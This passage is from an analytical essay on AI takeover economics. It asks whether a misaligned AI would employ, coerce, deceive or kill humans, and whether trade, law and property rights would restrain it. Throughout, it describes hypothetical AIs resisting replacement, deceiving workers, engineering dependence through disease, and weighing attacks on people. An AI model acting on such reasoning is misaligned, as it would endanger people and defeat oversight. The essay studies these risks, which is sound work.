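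Yudkowsky's historical example is the European conquest of the Americas. Europeans could gain by trading with Native Americans, but their labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. The response is that conquest may indeed be more profitable, but peaceful trade would still have made Europe richer than no contact at all.

If courts protected the worker's plot, an AI system would have to pay to use it. The worker could rent it out for as much as $120 a day, buy food elsewhere and keep repairing computers. But a worker who rented the plot from someone else would probably lose it to the higher bidder. Secure property rights would do much less to protect people who have only their labour than people who own something AI systems would pay for.

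### Ants and the cost of dealing

People sometimes dismiss the idea of trade between humans and AI by saying "we don't trade with ants". Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that the comparison is misleading because ants could do a lot of useful work, such as clearing pipes, cleaning the outsides of tall buildings and carrying glue into cracks. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if it were sugar. Grace guesses that a colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day, while light cleaning by people costs about $35 an hour.

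In her view, this trade doesn't happen because people can't communicate with ants. Nobody can tell them what needs doing or promise them a reward, and an ant may not be able to keep a bargain it made five minutes ago. Even a simple deal would help both sides. If ants understood that leaving a house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, nobody would need to poison them.

AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle would not apply to them. Grace doubts that an AI would need to share all its ideas with people to trade with them, since "go over there and we won't kill you" would be a useful message to send to ants. But she sees people as having less to offer in one respect, because ants can do many things that humans can't, while AI systems may eventually be able to do everything that humans can. Ants also need very little food, so work of little value would cover their upkeep,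 whereas a person has to produce far more.

Even an AI that can talk to people would have to spend time and effort trading with them. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, Steve Newman argues that an AI could often finish a job in less time than it would take to explain it to a person. The AI would also have to find the worker and agree a price. Checking the work takes further effort, as it does for the requesters on RentAHuman who demand photographs and video before they pay.

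Newman also argues that low-quality work can be expensive even when the labour is cheap. Suppose a job uses a component worth $1,000, which a person ruins one time in 20 and an AI one time in 1,000. The person's mistakes cost $50 per job on average and the AI's cost $1. If hiring the person frees computing time worth $30, the AI should do the job itself, even if the person works for nothing. For surgery or driving, where mistakes can kill, the difference in quality would matter even more.

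A reader of Newman's essay defended Smith by arguing that AI would be too expensive to hire for ordinary jobs because it would be busy with research worth trillions of dollars. Customers would therefore accept slower or worse human work. That is possible if computing power stays scarce enough. But explaining jobs to people and checking their work also take the AI's time, so both become more expensive as that time becomes more valuable. Long jobs that need little instruction would be affected less than short ones.

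Both Newman and Smith worry about the speed of change. Smith imagines AI taking over medicine and then, ten years later, moving to more valuable work. By then medical schools would have declined, and few people would be able to take the jobs back. Ricardo's theorem can be used to work out which job a person should do at any moment, but not whether they could learn it before a different job becomes the best one for them.

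### Energy that both sides could use

People and AI both need energy, which Salib and Goldstein regard as the most important limit on their argument. An AI that is short of chips can save them by hiring people. People don't need chips to live, so it can pay them in energy or anything else it has in plenty. But if it is short of energy, it wastes energy by hiring people to do work that it could do more efficiently. It would then have an incentive to seize the world's power supply and leave people to starve.

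One commenter on Tabarrok's essay describes the roughly 100 watts a person needs as a biological minimum wage. If a better AI could run on ten watts, the energy that supports one human worker could support ten AI workers. People could still have a comparative advantage in something, but an AI short of energy would get more done by replacing them.

Smith accepts that AI owners could bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food. He points out that farms growing crops for distant markets take most of the water in the Colorado River, sometimes leaving nearby households short. In late nineteenth-century India, growing cash crops is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions. In these cases, richer buyers could get resources by paying more, without having to seize them.

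Smith doubts that energy will be the main limit on AI. The cost of building a chip factory has doubled about every four years, while energy prices have not changed much, so something other than energy must be making computing power expensive. The specialised machines and know-how needed to make chips can't be used to feed people. This is a good reason to think that people and AI will not compete fiercely for energy while chips are hard to make. If AI systems learned to build chip factories quickly and cheaply, energy and land would become the scarce resources instead.

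Salib and Goldstein give the prime-number AI a goal it can never finish, because otherwise its time might lose its value and it would stop hiring people. But an AI with such a goal can always use more computing power, which requires more electricity and more land for solar panels. It therefore has a reason to want resources that people need to live, as well as a reason to hire them.

Yudkowsky takes this to its extreme with an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so the AI would lose very little by leaving a gap for it. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault can easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to hand it over. Offering him a biscuit that he values at $77 would not work either, because he can buy one for less elsewhere.

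The argument concerns an AI that does not care about people at all. Yudkowsky agrees that Arnault would spend the $77 if he wanted to, and the cost is so small that even a slight concern for people might be enough. He also assumes that some AI would want all the energy it could get. He expects companies to build such systems because an easygoing AI would be worse at solving hard problems and so less profitable.

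Smith has since made clear that he never meant to promise everyone a job. In a preface to his essay, republished in 2026, he writes that comparative advantage will protect workers only if something limits AI without limiting people. He suggests laws to stop data centres taking too much of the energy and land that people need. A government could pass such laws while people own the AI and can enforce limits on its use. Smith assumes in his essay that they do, but he also worries that AI will demand ownership of its own means of production.

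## Whether an AI in control would keep people as workers

If an AI took over, acting for itself rather than for human owners, and still needed human labour, it could set the terms on which people worked. Those people would be a labour class, doing the work the AI still needed under its direction and with no say over its aims. How long the AI kept them would depend on the resources their work required and on what machines could do instead.

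An AI in control could keep a labour class without enslaving it. It could pay wages, and workers might live well and change jobs freely, even though every employer answered to the AI. It could deceive people into thinking they worked for an ordinary company or their own government. It could make them dependent by controlling something they need to live, such as medicine or food. Or it could hold them captive. These forms overlap, since a well-paid engineer may not know that she works for the AI.

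Captive workers are coerced, and so are dependent workers if the AI would withhold treatment from anyone who stopped working. Deceived workers face no threat, but they cannot judge the bargain because they do not know what they are helping to build.

### Workers in two takeover stories

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in 2025, has two endings. In the one where companies and governments keep racing, a misaligned AI called Agent-5 manages a building boom in 2028. The United States and China set up special economic zones and waive most regulations there. People who have lost their jobs to AI move in for very high salaries and company shares, and the AI uses phones and smart glasses to direct every detail of their work building factories. The workers are deceived into believing that the factories serve their own country.

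By the end of that year the zones make a million robots a month, about two years earlier than Denain and Rivière thought plausible for human-run industry. *AI 2027* assumes that a million superintelligent managers could convert factories about five times as fast as governments did in the Second World War. In the story, the robot economy relies on human mines at first, and it grows faster because it can buy from the human economy and strip it for parts.

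In one scenario, people realise in 2029 that they are obsolete. A few still earn money from the robots, for example by collecting old equipment and selling it for scrap. Others keep doing their old jobs, though the work is no longer needed, or live on a generous universal income. The AI does not kill people as soon as it can do without their work, because it prioritises certainty over speed. It would lose very little by starting to colonise space a few years late, but it could lose everything if an attack failed. In 2030 it kills them to take the land where they live.

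Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a different story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their escaped AI, Sable, relies more on making people depend on it. It secretly causes an illness, and people keep its infrastructure running and give it more computing power because they need the treatments it designs. Robots later take over the work.

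Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, that they chose a slow and understandable version of events. They could have skipped straight to superintelligence by having Sable's developer tell it to improve itself as much as possible. So the period in which Sable needs workers is partly a storytelling choice.

Neither story has a lasting class of human workers. That agreement is weak evidence, because their writers share many assumptions about AI. *AI 2027* also compares its forecasting to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. If Lee is right that robots will lag far behind AI's other abilities, the period of human labour could last decades instead of a year or two, and many people would spend their whole working lives in it.

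### When force pays

Neither AI relies mainly on captives, although human rulers often have. To explain when rulers do so, the economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that a society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who live without working, but never all three.

Suppose a family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year and needs 40 to live. If good land is free, the family will not work for a landowner who offers less than 100 sacks, so he gains nothing by hiring them. If he can force them to stay, he can take up to 60 sacks. But if all the land has owners and many families need work, competition for work will push the wage down towards 40 sacks, and the landowner will get nearly 60 without using force. Landowners therefore gain most from force where workers are scarce and land is plentiful.

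The Atlantic slave trade fits this pattern. In *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade*, John Wentworth argues that traders paid to ship captives to the Americas, rather than put them to work in Africa, because the Americas had more land and fewer people to work it, so labour was worth more there.

However, a shortage of workers does not always lead employers to use force. The Black Death made workers scarce across Europe in the fourteenth century, yet serfdom declined in the west and later became harsher in the east. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model that can explain both outcomes. In the model, an employer can spend money on force to make a worker accept a worse deal and work harder. Scarce labour raises the value of what each worker produces, which makes force more worthwhile. But it can also improve the worker's alternatives,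 such as a job in a nearby town, and then keeping the worker costs more. Whether employers use more force depends on which effect is larger.

An AI with plenty of chips and good designs but few robots would gain a great deal from each extra worker, like Domar's landowner with empty fields. If it also controlled every employer and border, workers would have nowhere better to go, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model would predict more coercion.

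But an AI with that much control might not need captives. If it also owned the farms, people would have to work for little more than their food, like landless families in a crowded country. Captivity would be more useful to an AI that ruled only part of the world, since its workers could otherwise leave. Such an AI would also be less secure, because the countries it did not control could attack its power lines and data centres.

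Supervision would probably be cheaper for an AI than it was for landowners, who had to pay overseers. An AI could watch every worker through cameras, using some computing power. This would work well for digging a trench, where the AI can see how much the worker has dug. It would work much less well for a technician who knows from experience how a chipmaking machine behaves, because the technician could hide a developing fault or keep quiet about how to fix it. An AI would at first find such workers the hardest to replace, so it would have a strong reason to pay them well even if it used force on others.

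Paying workers could also cost the AI less than it appears to. If the AI planned to get rid of its workers, it could give them shares, as Agent-5's zones do, and never honour those shares.

Unlike landowners who depended on peasants, an AI could build robots to replace its workers. Escapes, strikes and sabotage would give it more reason to do so. Coerced labour might therefore be profitable for a while without becoming permanent.

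### A worker's keep and the price of a robot

Wentworth imagines a dictator who owns every industry on some islands, cannot trade with the outside world and wants as much construction as possible. The dictator has some people grow bananas only because the builders have to eat. An AI that did not care about people would likewise feed them only so that they could work.

Suppose it costs the AI $5 a day to keep and supervise a person. A robot's daily cost is its price divided by the number of days it lasts, plus what it costs to run. With invented figures for two robots, the comparison looks like this:

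| Worker | Daily cost |
|---|---|
| Person | $5.00 |
| $20,000 robot that lasts 5 years and costs $5 a day to run | $15.96 |
| $5,000 robot that lasts 10 years and costs $1 a day to run | $2.37 |

If a person and the two robots each do the same amount of work in a day, the person is worth keeping when the alternative is the $20,000 robot, but not when it is the $5,000 one.

A robot may do more work than a person because it doesn't sleep. If the $20,000 robot does three people's work, it costs $5.32 for each person it replaces, which makes the person only slightly cheaper. Durability matters as much as price. The $5,000 robot would have to last about three years and five months to match the person's cost, so if Lee is right that robots will keep wearing out quickly, people could stay cheaper for a long time even if robot prices are low.

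The $5 a day also covers only the worker. If each worker had one child or elderly relative who cost another $3 a day, the total would be $8 a day, and the $20,000 robot working around the clock would be cheaper. An AI interested only in output would have no reason to pay for a child's upbringing if it expected robots to be ready before the child could work. It might first cut off support for people who could not work well, and only later replace those who could.

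These calculations treat all jobs alike, but robots would take over some sooner than others, and a few people could still be worth keeping as workers long after most were not. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that many would be. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, which accompanies their book, they argue that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

### If the AI is indifferent

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI with no concern at all for people would kill them once it no longer needed workers, rather than leave them alone, even if it wasn't hostile to them.

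He argues that an AI could take energy from both the Sun and Earth, in reply to people who expect it to take the Sun's energy and ignore Earth. It would harvest living things as long as they yielded more energy than harvesting them used. He recalls, without having rechecked the calculation, that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight there. On that figure, the AI would get a small, one-time gain equal to about ten days of sunlight.

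People would also die if the AI enclosed the Sun, because Earth would freeze. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the essay, thinks damage to Earth's climate from rapid industrial growth is a much more plausible danger. The AI would not have to target anyone, because factories and solar panels would spread, as they do in *AI 2027*, until people had nowhere to live.

Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Another commenter replies that several superintelligent guards for each person would use far less energy than a human body. That seems right for an AI with a large, secure economy, but a weaker AI that had only just taken power might be unable to spare the guards.

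Soares also expects trade to end once an AI can rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner. He accepts that many horses survived the end of their working lives because people like having them around, and thinks an AI that felt the same about people would spare them. He worries that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people that way.

### What it would take to keep people alive

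Yudkowsky has estimated that eight billion people, at about 100 watts each, need 800 gigawatts. That is less than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. Leaving Earth its normal sunlight would take far more power, roughly 170 million gigawatts, or about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output.

The 800 gigawatts is only the energy in people's food, and growing food takes much more energy than the food contains. If crops turned 1% of the sunlight that reached them into food, feeding one person would take 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels that converted 20% of the same light would produce 2,000 watts of electricity, so the AI would give up 2,000 watts to feed that person, rather than 100. For eight billion people that comes to 16,000 gigawatts, more than four times what the world's power stations now produce.

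At five cents a kilowatt-hour, 2,000 watts is worth $2.40 a day, about the full daily cost of the $5,000 robot. The AI would have to pay for the panels first, so its loss would be smaller. But real farms turn less than 1% of the sunlight into food for people, because fields lie bare for part of the year, people do not eat the stalks and livestock eat much of the harvest. People also need water, warmth and breathable air. To save energy, an AI could make food in factories, if it knew how.

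How much this matters depends on how far the AI has expanded. On Earth, growing people's food would take up a noticeable amount of land that could otherwise hold solar panels. If the AI could use all of the Sun's output, growing that food would take about one part in five trillion of it.

### If the AI cares slightly

Christiano argues that even a tiny preference for or against human survival could decide what an AI does, because it would give up so little by sparing people. In his comment on Soares's essay, he guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. He thinks keeping Earth habitable would slow its expansion by closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting wildlife and on many other things they care about only a little.

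Soares replied that his essay was only about an AI with no concern for humans at all. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he thinks it might then build its own improved imitation of them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely complete indifference is and what an AI with slight concern would do.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI takes over, about half of all people will die on average, and the chance of extinction is about 25%. He attributes about 15 percentage points of that 25% to industrial expansion, 4 to AI systems that want to kill people or change them drastically, and 5 to the takeover itself.

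He thinks there is an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. They could care about people themselves, or want a reward from someone else who did, such as an alien civilisation they might meet later. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that AI systems would have the motive and that it would keep people alive.

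A slight motive to protect people might not be enough if the AI was impatient and saw even a month's delay as a major loss. Several AI systems might be racing to expand, and one that stopped to protect people could lose much of its share to the others. The AI might also never get around to it. Greenblatt points out that people and organisations rarely act on extremely low priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, even when doing so would take very few resources.

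These estimates are rough. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort, and in comments on Soares's essay he first gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered it to about 20%. One reader of the notes accepts the basic argument but puts the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15%, which would reduce Greenblatt's 70% to about 10%. Neither bases these figures on measurements of real AI systems.

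An AI that cares about people might still let them die, even when saving them would take only a small share of the resources it could reach. The same reader imagines an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it gains as worth 1,000. It would give up to eight million stars to save eight billion people, so it would readily spare the solar system. But it would let everyone die if saving them delayed it enough to lose a galaxy of 100 billion stars, even if that galaxy were only a billionth of everything it could reach.

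Christiano's comparison with human spending works because an extra $100 means little to a rich person. An AI that valued its trillionth star as much as its first would have no resources to spare in that sense. His argument is much stronger if an AI values each additional resource less than the last, or if it has several aims and sets aside a share of its resources for each.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a different objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on their book's website. They say an AI would have to care about people in exactly the right way. Just as conservationists might remove child-killing mosquitoes from nature if they could, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might edit out whatever it disliked. It might hold society to the values of the 2020s for ever, or decide that nematode worms count as people and build a paradise for them instead. *AI 2027*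 ends similarly, with human-like creatures, as different from people as corgis are from wolves, sitting in offices and approving of the AI's work.

These examples are good evidence that a slightly caring AI might not give people a good life. They are weaker evidence that it would kill people, since people survive in several of them. Greenblatt counts drastic changes to people without their consent as deaths, so his estimates include some of the outcomes that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

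Christiano thinks people are more likely to die in a conflict between AI systems than because a secure AI wanted their resources. AI systems as a group lose almost nothing from a few days' delay, but one of them can lose most of its share if a rival moves first. Weak AI systems might also kill large numbers of people while trying to take power. Greenblatt sees a possible reason for restraint, since an AI in the middle of a takeover may still want human allies, who would be harder to keep if it killed people.

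## Whether AI systems would gain from human law and property

If several AI systems shared the world, they would need a way to settle disputes without fighting, since any of them might lose most of what it had to a rival that attacked first. People already use contracts, property and courts for this. Some writers expect AI systems to keep these institutions for their own benefit, and think the same law would keep people safe.

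### Law between strangers

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that it matters more for robots to obey the law than to share human values. He compares living alongside robots to moving abroad, where a newcomer would care less about how the locals answered a survey of values than about whether they were likely to rob him. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson wants them to be able and law-abiding, because they will then make good trading partners. Later, when people have no skills worth buying, they would be like retirees in a foreign country, who mainly need the locals to respect their savings. He thinks people could prosper for a long time if the robots kept the peace with them under the same law that the robots used among themselves.

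Another of his posts, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, points out that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act differently. Each side only has to understand the other and know what behaviour to expect.

Neither Hanson's argument for the later period nor Guive's, in *The case for AI property rights*, requires human labour to be worth anything. Guive argues that if a group of AI systems seized people's property, each system would have to wonder whether its own property would be next, and fewer would work or invest. His example is Alaska, which has a total wealth of roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war. He thinks they don't seize that wealth mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards.

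In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) expects some AI agents to be misaligned and to seek freedom, either by escaping or by asking for legal rights. Many safety researchers work on preventing escape. Barnett would instead grant such systems legal freedoms, so that they could pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive anyone.

### Why both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein turned this idea into a formal model. It starts from present law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. Salib said on the podcast AXRP (episode 44, 2025) that this arrangement probably makes a catastrophe more likely.

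Suppose a company has an AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40%. The company would gain by replacing it with an AI whose goals overlap by 80%, so the first AI has a reason to resist being replaced. Police and perhaps soldiers would side with the company, which gives the AI a reason to disable them too.

In the model, people attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI attacks by permanently preventing people from pursuing their goals. Either side can also leave the other alone. The numbers represent the value each side ends up with:

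| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI holds back, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for people either way, and the same is true for the AI. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have preferred peace. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

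Salib and Goldstein say the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their exact size. They assume that war destroys resources, that the winner takes what remains, that striking first is better than being struck, and that two attacks do more damage than one. They admit other models of the conflict are possible, but choose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects people to delete it has nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only if the payoffs were right. If people respected that right but made the AI work mostly for them, people might get 3,500 and the AI 1,500. The AI would obey, since attacking would bring it only 1,000, and people would prefer this arrangement to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But such a deal works only if the two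 sides have more than 4,000 to share. They would not have enough if war were more destructive and a one-sided attack brought in only 3,999. People would also be tempted to withdraw a right that left them worse off, and the AI would know this.

### How contracts could change the outcome

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make enforceable contracts. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. Without a court, each side would do best by taking what the other offered and giving nothing back, so neither would trade. In their model, each side then gets a payoff of 1, compared with 3 from an honest exchange. If a court makes cheats pay damages, cheating an honest partner yields only 2, so both sides do better by honouring the contract.

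A contract between humans and AI systems not to go to war would be worthless, because the losers would have no court in which to sue. Small trade contracts are enforceable, and the two sides can make them repeatedly, whereas an attack can happen only once. If an attack earns the attacker 5,000 and each round of trade earns each side 3, peace is the better choice once trade lasts at least 1,667 rounds.

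An AI would also need the right to sue anyone who damaged it and the right to own property, since its owner could otherwise confiscate whatever it earned. Salib and Goldstein take no firm view on votes for AI systems. They would deny AI systems the rights to privacy, to copy themselves and to improve their own abilities, because each right could let an AI become much stronger before people noticed.

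### What the 1,667 rounds leave out

In the model, an attacker ends up with a total of 5,000, however much it has already earned from trade. An AI that has earned 5,001 would therefore lose by attacking. In reality, it would keep the benefit of computing time it had already used. Past gains should therefore not affect the decision, and the AI should compare 5,000 with the value of future trade.

In the three-round game in Salib and Goldstein's appendix, peace survives only because attackers forfeit what they have already earned. A one-sided attack earns the attacker 10, mutual attack earns each side 2, and a round of honest trade earns each side 4. Three rounds of trade therefore earn 12, which beats 10. But if attackers kept their earlier gains, an AI that traded twice and then attacked would have 18. People would foresee this and attack first, the AI would foresee that too, and by the same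 reasoning peace would fail from the first round. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that cooperation needs a game with no fixed end, but their example has one.

The model also leaves out discounting, which means giving later gains less weight than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would just mean more rounds before peace became the better choice, but that is true only if the AI is patient enough. Let *d* be the weight an AI gives to the next round compared with the present one. Endless trade is then worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is greater than 0.9994. If *d* is 0.999, endless trade is worth 3,000, so no number of rounds could bring the total to 5,000.

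How much patience this requires depends on how often the two sides trade:

| One round of trade every | Least weight the AI must give to gains a year away |
|---|---|
| Day | 80% |
| Week | 97% |
| Month | 99.3% |
| Year | 99.94% |

With daily trade, an attack is worth about four and a half years of gains from trade, and an AI with long-term goals could easily be patient enough to prefer peace. With yearly trade, an attack is worth 1,667 years of gains. The payoffs are invented, so the model can't be used to tell which case is closer to reality. In the model, peace depends on how large the yearly gains from trade are compared with what an attacker could seize.

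The risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. If the chance of trade ending permanently were more than 0.06% a day, or about 20% a year, even a perfectly patient AI would do better to attack. An AI that expected robots to replace human workers within a few years could face a risk of that size.

The amount an attacker could seize might also grow. If people saved their 3 from every round and an attacker could take the savings, that amount would rise from 5,000 to 35,000 over 10,000 rounds. Trade would then have to become more valuable too, as it might in a richer economy.

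### Trust between the two sides

Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side may attack because it expects the other to. An AI that foresees an attack gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by continuing to trade. Mutual attack therefore remains an equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing its plan alone. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, but think the larger rewards from trade would lead both sides to choose peace.

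Whether an AI does better by trading with people than by attacking them depends on how much larger the rewards of trade are. Suppose trade is worth *V* in total, and the AI puts the chance that people will keep trading at *p*. Trading gives it *pV* on average, while attacking gives it 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Trading is better when *p* is greater than 1,000/(*V* − 4,000).

| Total value of trade | How sure the AI must be that people will not attack |
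|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

Even after 1,667 rounds' worth of trade, the case for peace is extremely fragile. Salib and Goldstein say that peace is the "risk-dominant" outcome, which in a game like this means it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other side is equally likely to attack or cooperate. In their three-round example, the two choices tie at 6 each. In the main model, peace is risk-dominant only when trade is worth more than 6,000.

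These figures strengthen their case for granting rights early, before AI systems are strong enough to threaten anyone. At that stage, people could take everything an AI produced. If they agreed to share it, they would be giving up something they could have kept, which would be a more convincing sign of peaceful intentions than a promise.

### How strong the AI can be

Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AI systems that could seriously threaten people but could not count on winning with few losses. People can control much weaker systems without giving them rights, and much stronger ones could attack at almost no risk to themselves. The claim also depends on human labour staying valuable to the AI.

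In their example, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 40% of the total to each side, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. But if the AI had a 90% chance of winning, war would be worth 72% to it and 8% to people. A peaceful split would still be possible, but only if the AI got at least 72%. If people began with most of the property, a law that let them keep it would not satisfy such an AI.

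Rights could also make an AI stronger, because it could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. An AI might have to disclose how it used its computing power, and could not improve its own abilities without human oversight. *Beyond Control*, an essay in favour of AI rights, explains that fines can deter an AI only if it owns something it could lose. The penalties would have to be severe, because a violation might make the AI harder to control even if it did no immediate harm.

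People could also keep the means to make war more damaging to an AI. A shutdown system that worked only some of the time would help, as would one that crippled the production of advanced chips in an emergency, since losing those chips would hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people. But an AI might try to disable such a system first, and the system could fail or go off by accident.

Salib and Goldstein argue that, for AI systems in this middle range, rights would at worst delay an inevitable war, although the delay could make it deadlier. They reach this conclusion by assuming that an AI without rights always attacks. If some of these systems would have stayed peaceful without rights, giving them wealth could create a new danger.

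Guive sees another benefit in paying AI systems. Developers would need their AI systems to voluntarily hand over some of their wages to cover the cost of training, which would give developers a commercial reason to make them well disposed. But an AI could want to repay its developer and still be indifferent to everyone else.

### Whether trade prevents war

Salib and Goldstein support their model with research on human conflicts. A 1999 review by Barbieri and Schneider found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. This gives the model some support, but the number of studies is weak evidence of how large the effect is, and countries may trade more because they are already at peace.

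Research within countries gives more specific evidence on whether trade reduces conflict. Jha found that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment by Jha and Shayo, Israelis who had the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The experiment assigned that chance at random, so it is better evidence of cause and effect than the study of Indian cities, but it measured votes rather than violence.

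All these studies concern people, who are roughly equal in ability and can't replace their trading partners with machines. The studies make it more plausible that an AI would keep the peace while it needed trade, but they can't show what it would do once it no longer needed trade.

### Property rights for AI systems only

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI systems would need to include people in their law. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on their book's website, they argue that one AI might come to dominate the rest, or that several might merge or build a joint successor. Either way, the resulting AI would have no equals with whom to share a legal system. If there were many AI systems, they could respect each other's property and still take ours, just as a farmer can take eggs from his hens without making his neighbours fear that he will rob them.

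AI systems might also have ways to trust each other that people could not use. They might inspect each other's workings to check for dishonest plans, or jointly build a new AI to look after their shared interests. People could not safely join in, because they could not tell a fair design from one that would cheat them.

Guive thinks these abilities would be less powerful than they sound. Neural networks, the programs behind today's AI, are opaque even to themselves, so sharing their code would not fully reveal their intentions. One party could also hide a flaw in a jointly built enforcer. He puts the chance that AI will improve its own software explosively at only 5 to 10%. Otherwise, he expects many different AI systems to gain power gradually inside organisations that also employ people, which would make it harder to separate AI property from human property.

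This is a reasonable answer to the claim that AI systems would act as one, but they could exclude people without trusting each other perfectly. They would only need to agree on who counted as an owner, and "AI systems only" is a simple rule. They might be able to adopt it without a revolt. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to use contracts and courts, as Hanson would hope, but also to help write, interpret and enforce the law. If they came to run the courts, they could decide whose property the courts protected.

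The post *Might law save us from uncaring AI* weighs the value of a person's property against the value of their work, as in the earlier example of the worker's plot. Guive's argument adds the risk that theft would destroy trust among the AI systems themselves. Suppose people own a share *h* of all wealth. If AI systems seized it, they would own everything, but with probability *q* the seizure would set off a collapse in which they lost everything. They have 1 − *h* if they leave people's property alone and can expect 1 − *q* if they take it, so leaving it alone is better when *q* is greater than *h*.

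If people owned half of everything, seizing their property would be a bad bet for AI systems only if the risk of collapse were above 50%, but if people owned 1%, a risk just above 1% would be enough. Hanson's retirees would therefore be safer once the AI economy had grown so large that their savings were a tiny part of it. The most dangerous time would be earlier, when AI systems had just become strong enough to win and people still owned nearly everything.

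In a thought experiment that resembles this earlier period, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions by running across a board marked with options. They predict that the city's human residents would soon hold nearly all the power, regardless of the law. The prediction is convincing for a city that mice own and govern, but less so for one where they own a single shed, because the residents would gain little by taking it. Even a small gain would be reason enough, though, if the residents were sure that taking the shed would not threaten their own homes.

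### How strong groups have treated weak groups' property

The question is therefore how often seizing one group's property has undermined everyone else's. Guive's clearest example of economic collapse is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and abolished private trade. Lenin retreated from the policy within a few years. But because the policy threatened nearly everyone's property and the country was also fighting a civil war, the example is weak evidence about what would happen if AI systems took property only from people.

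The Portuguese Inquisition is a closer match. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of how it seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant, because they could not recover their loans if the Inquisition imprisoned the borrower. Taking one group's property harmed others, as Guive would predict, yet the Inquisition carried on. It gained from the seizures while other people bore much of the harm. An AI might do the same if the lost trust mainly hurt its rivals.

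Conquerors have often left some property alone. Guive notes that the British let some royal houses in India keep their lands, which they held until 1948. But the Cherokees lost their land even though they had treaties with the United States government and had adopted the farming methods it encouraged. President Andrew Jackson's government sent them to Oklahoma in the 1830s. Guive considers this a mistake even from the government's point of view, because other tribes then had less reason to trust its offers, and costly wars became worse.

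That may be right, but American settlers went on buying, selling and investing under laws that protected their own property. This arrangement was stable, and it was much like the one Yudkowsky and Soares expect among AI systems. Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy, which Guive prefers, was also meant to obtain most of the tribes' land, by persuading them to farm in ways that needed less of it.

In Tasmania, British colonists killed much of the native population and moved the survivors to a penal colony. Guive says the colonists found no authorities to negotiate with. He concludes that seizure is most likely when a powerful society suddenly meets a much weaker one, and less likely when the two have developed under shared institutions. He compares the second case to Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach, where Amazon doesn't take the man's stock even though it is far better organised.

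The ice cream seller is safe partly because the state is stronger than Amazon. Foreign companies are a better test, since they can own property and sue in countries where they have no vote. Salib and Goldstein point out that few governments tax foreign companies enough to make these rights worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of having them there. The companies' safety therefore depends on continuing to provide those benefits.

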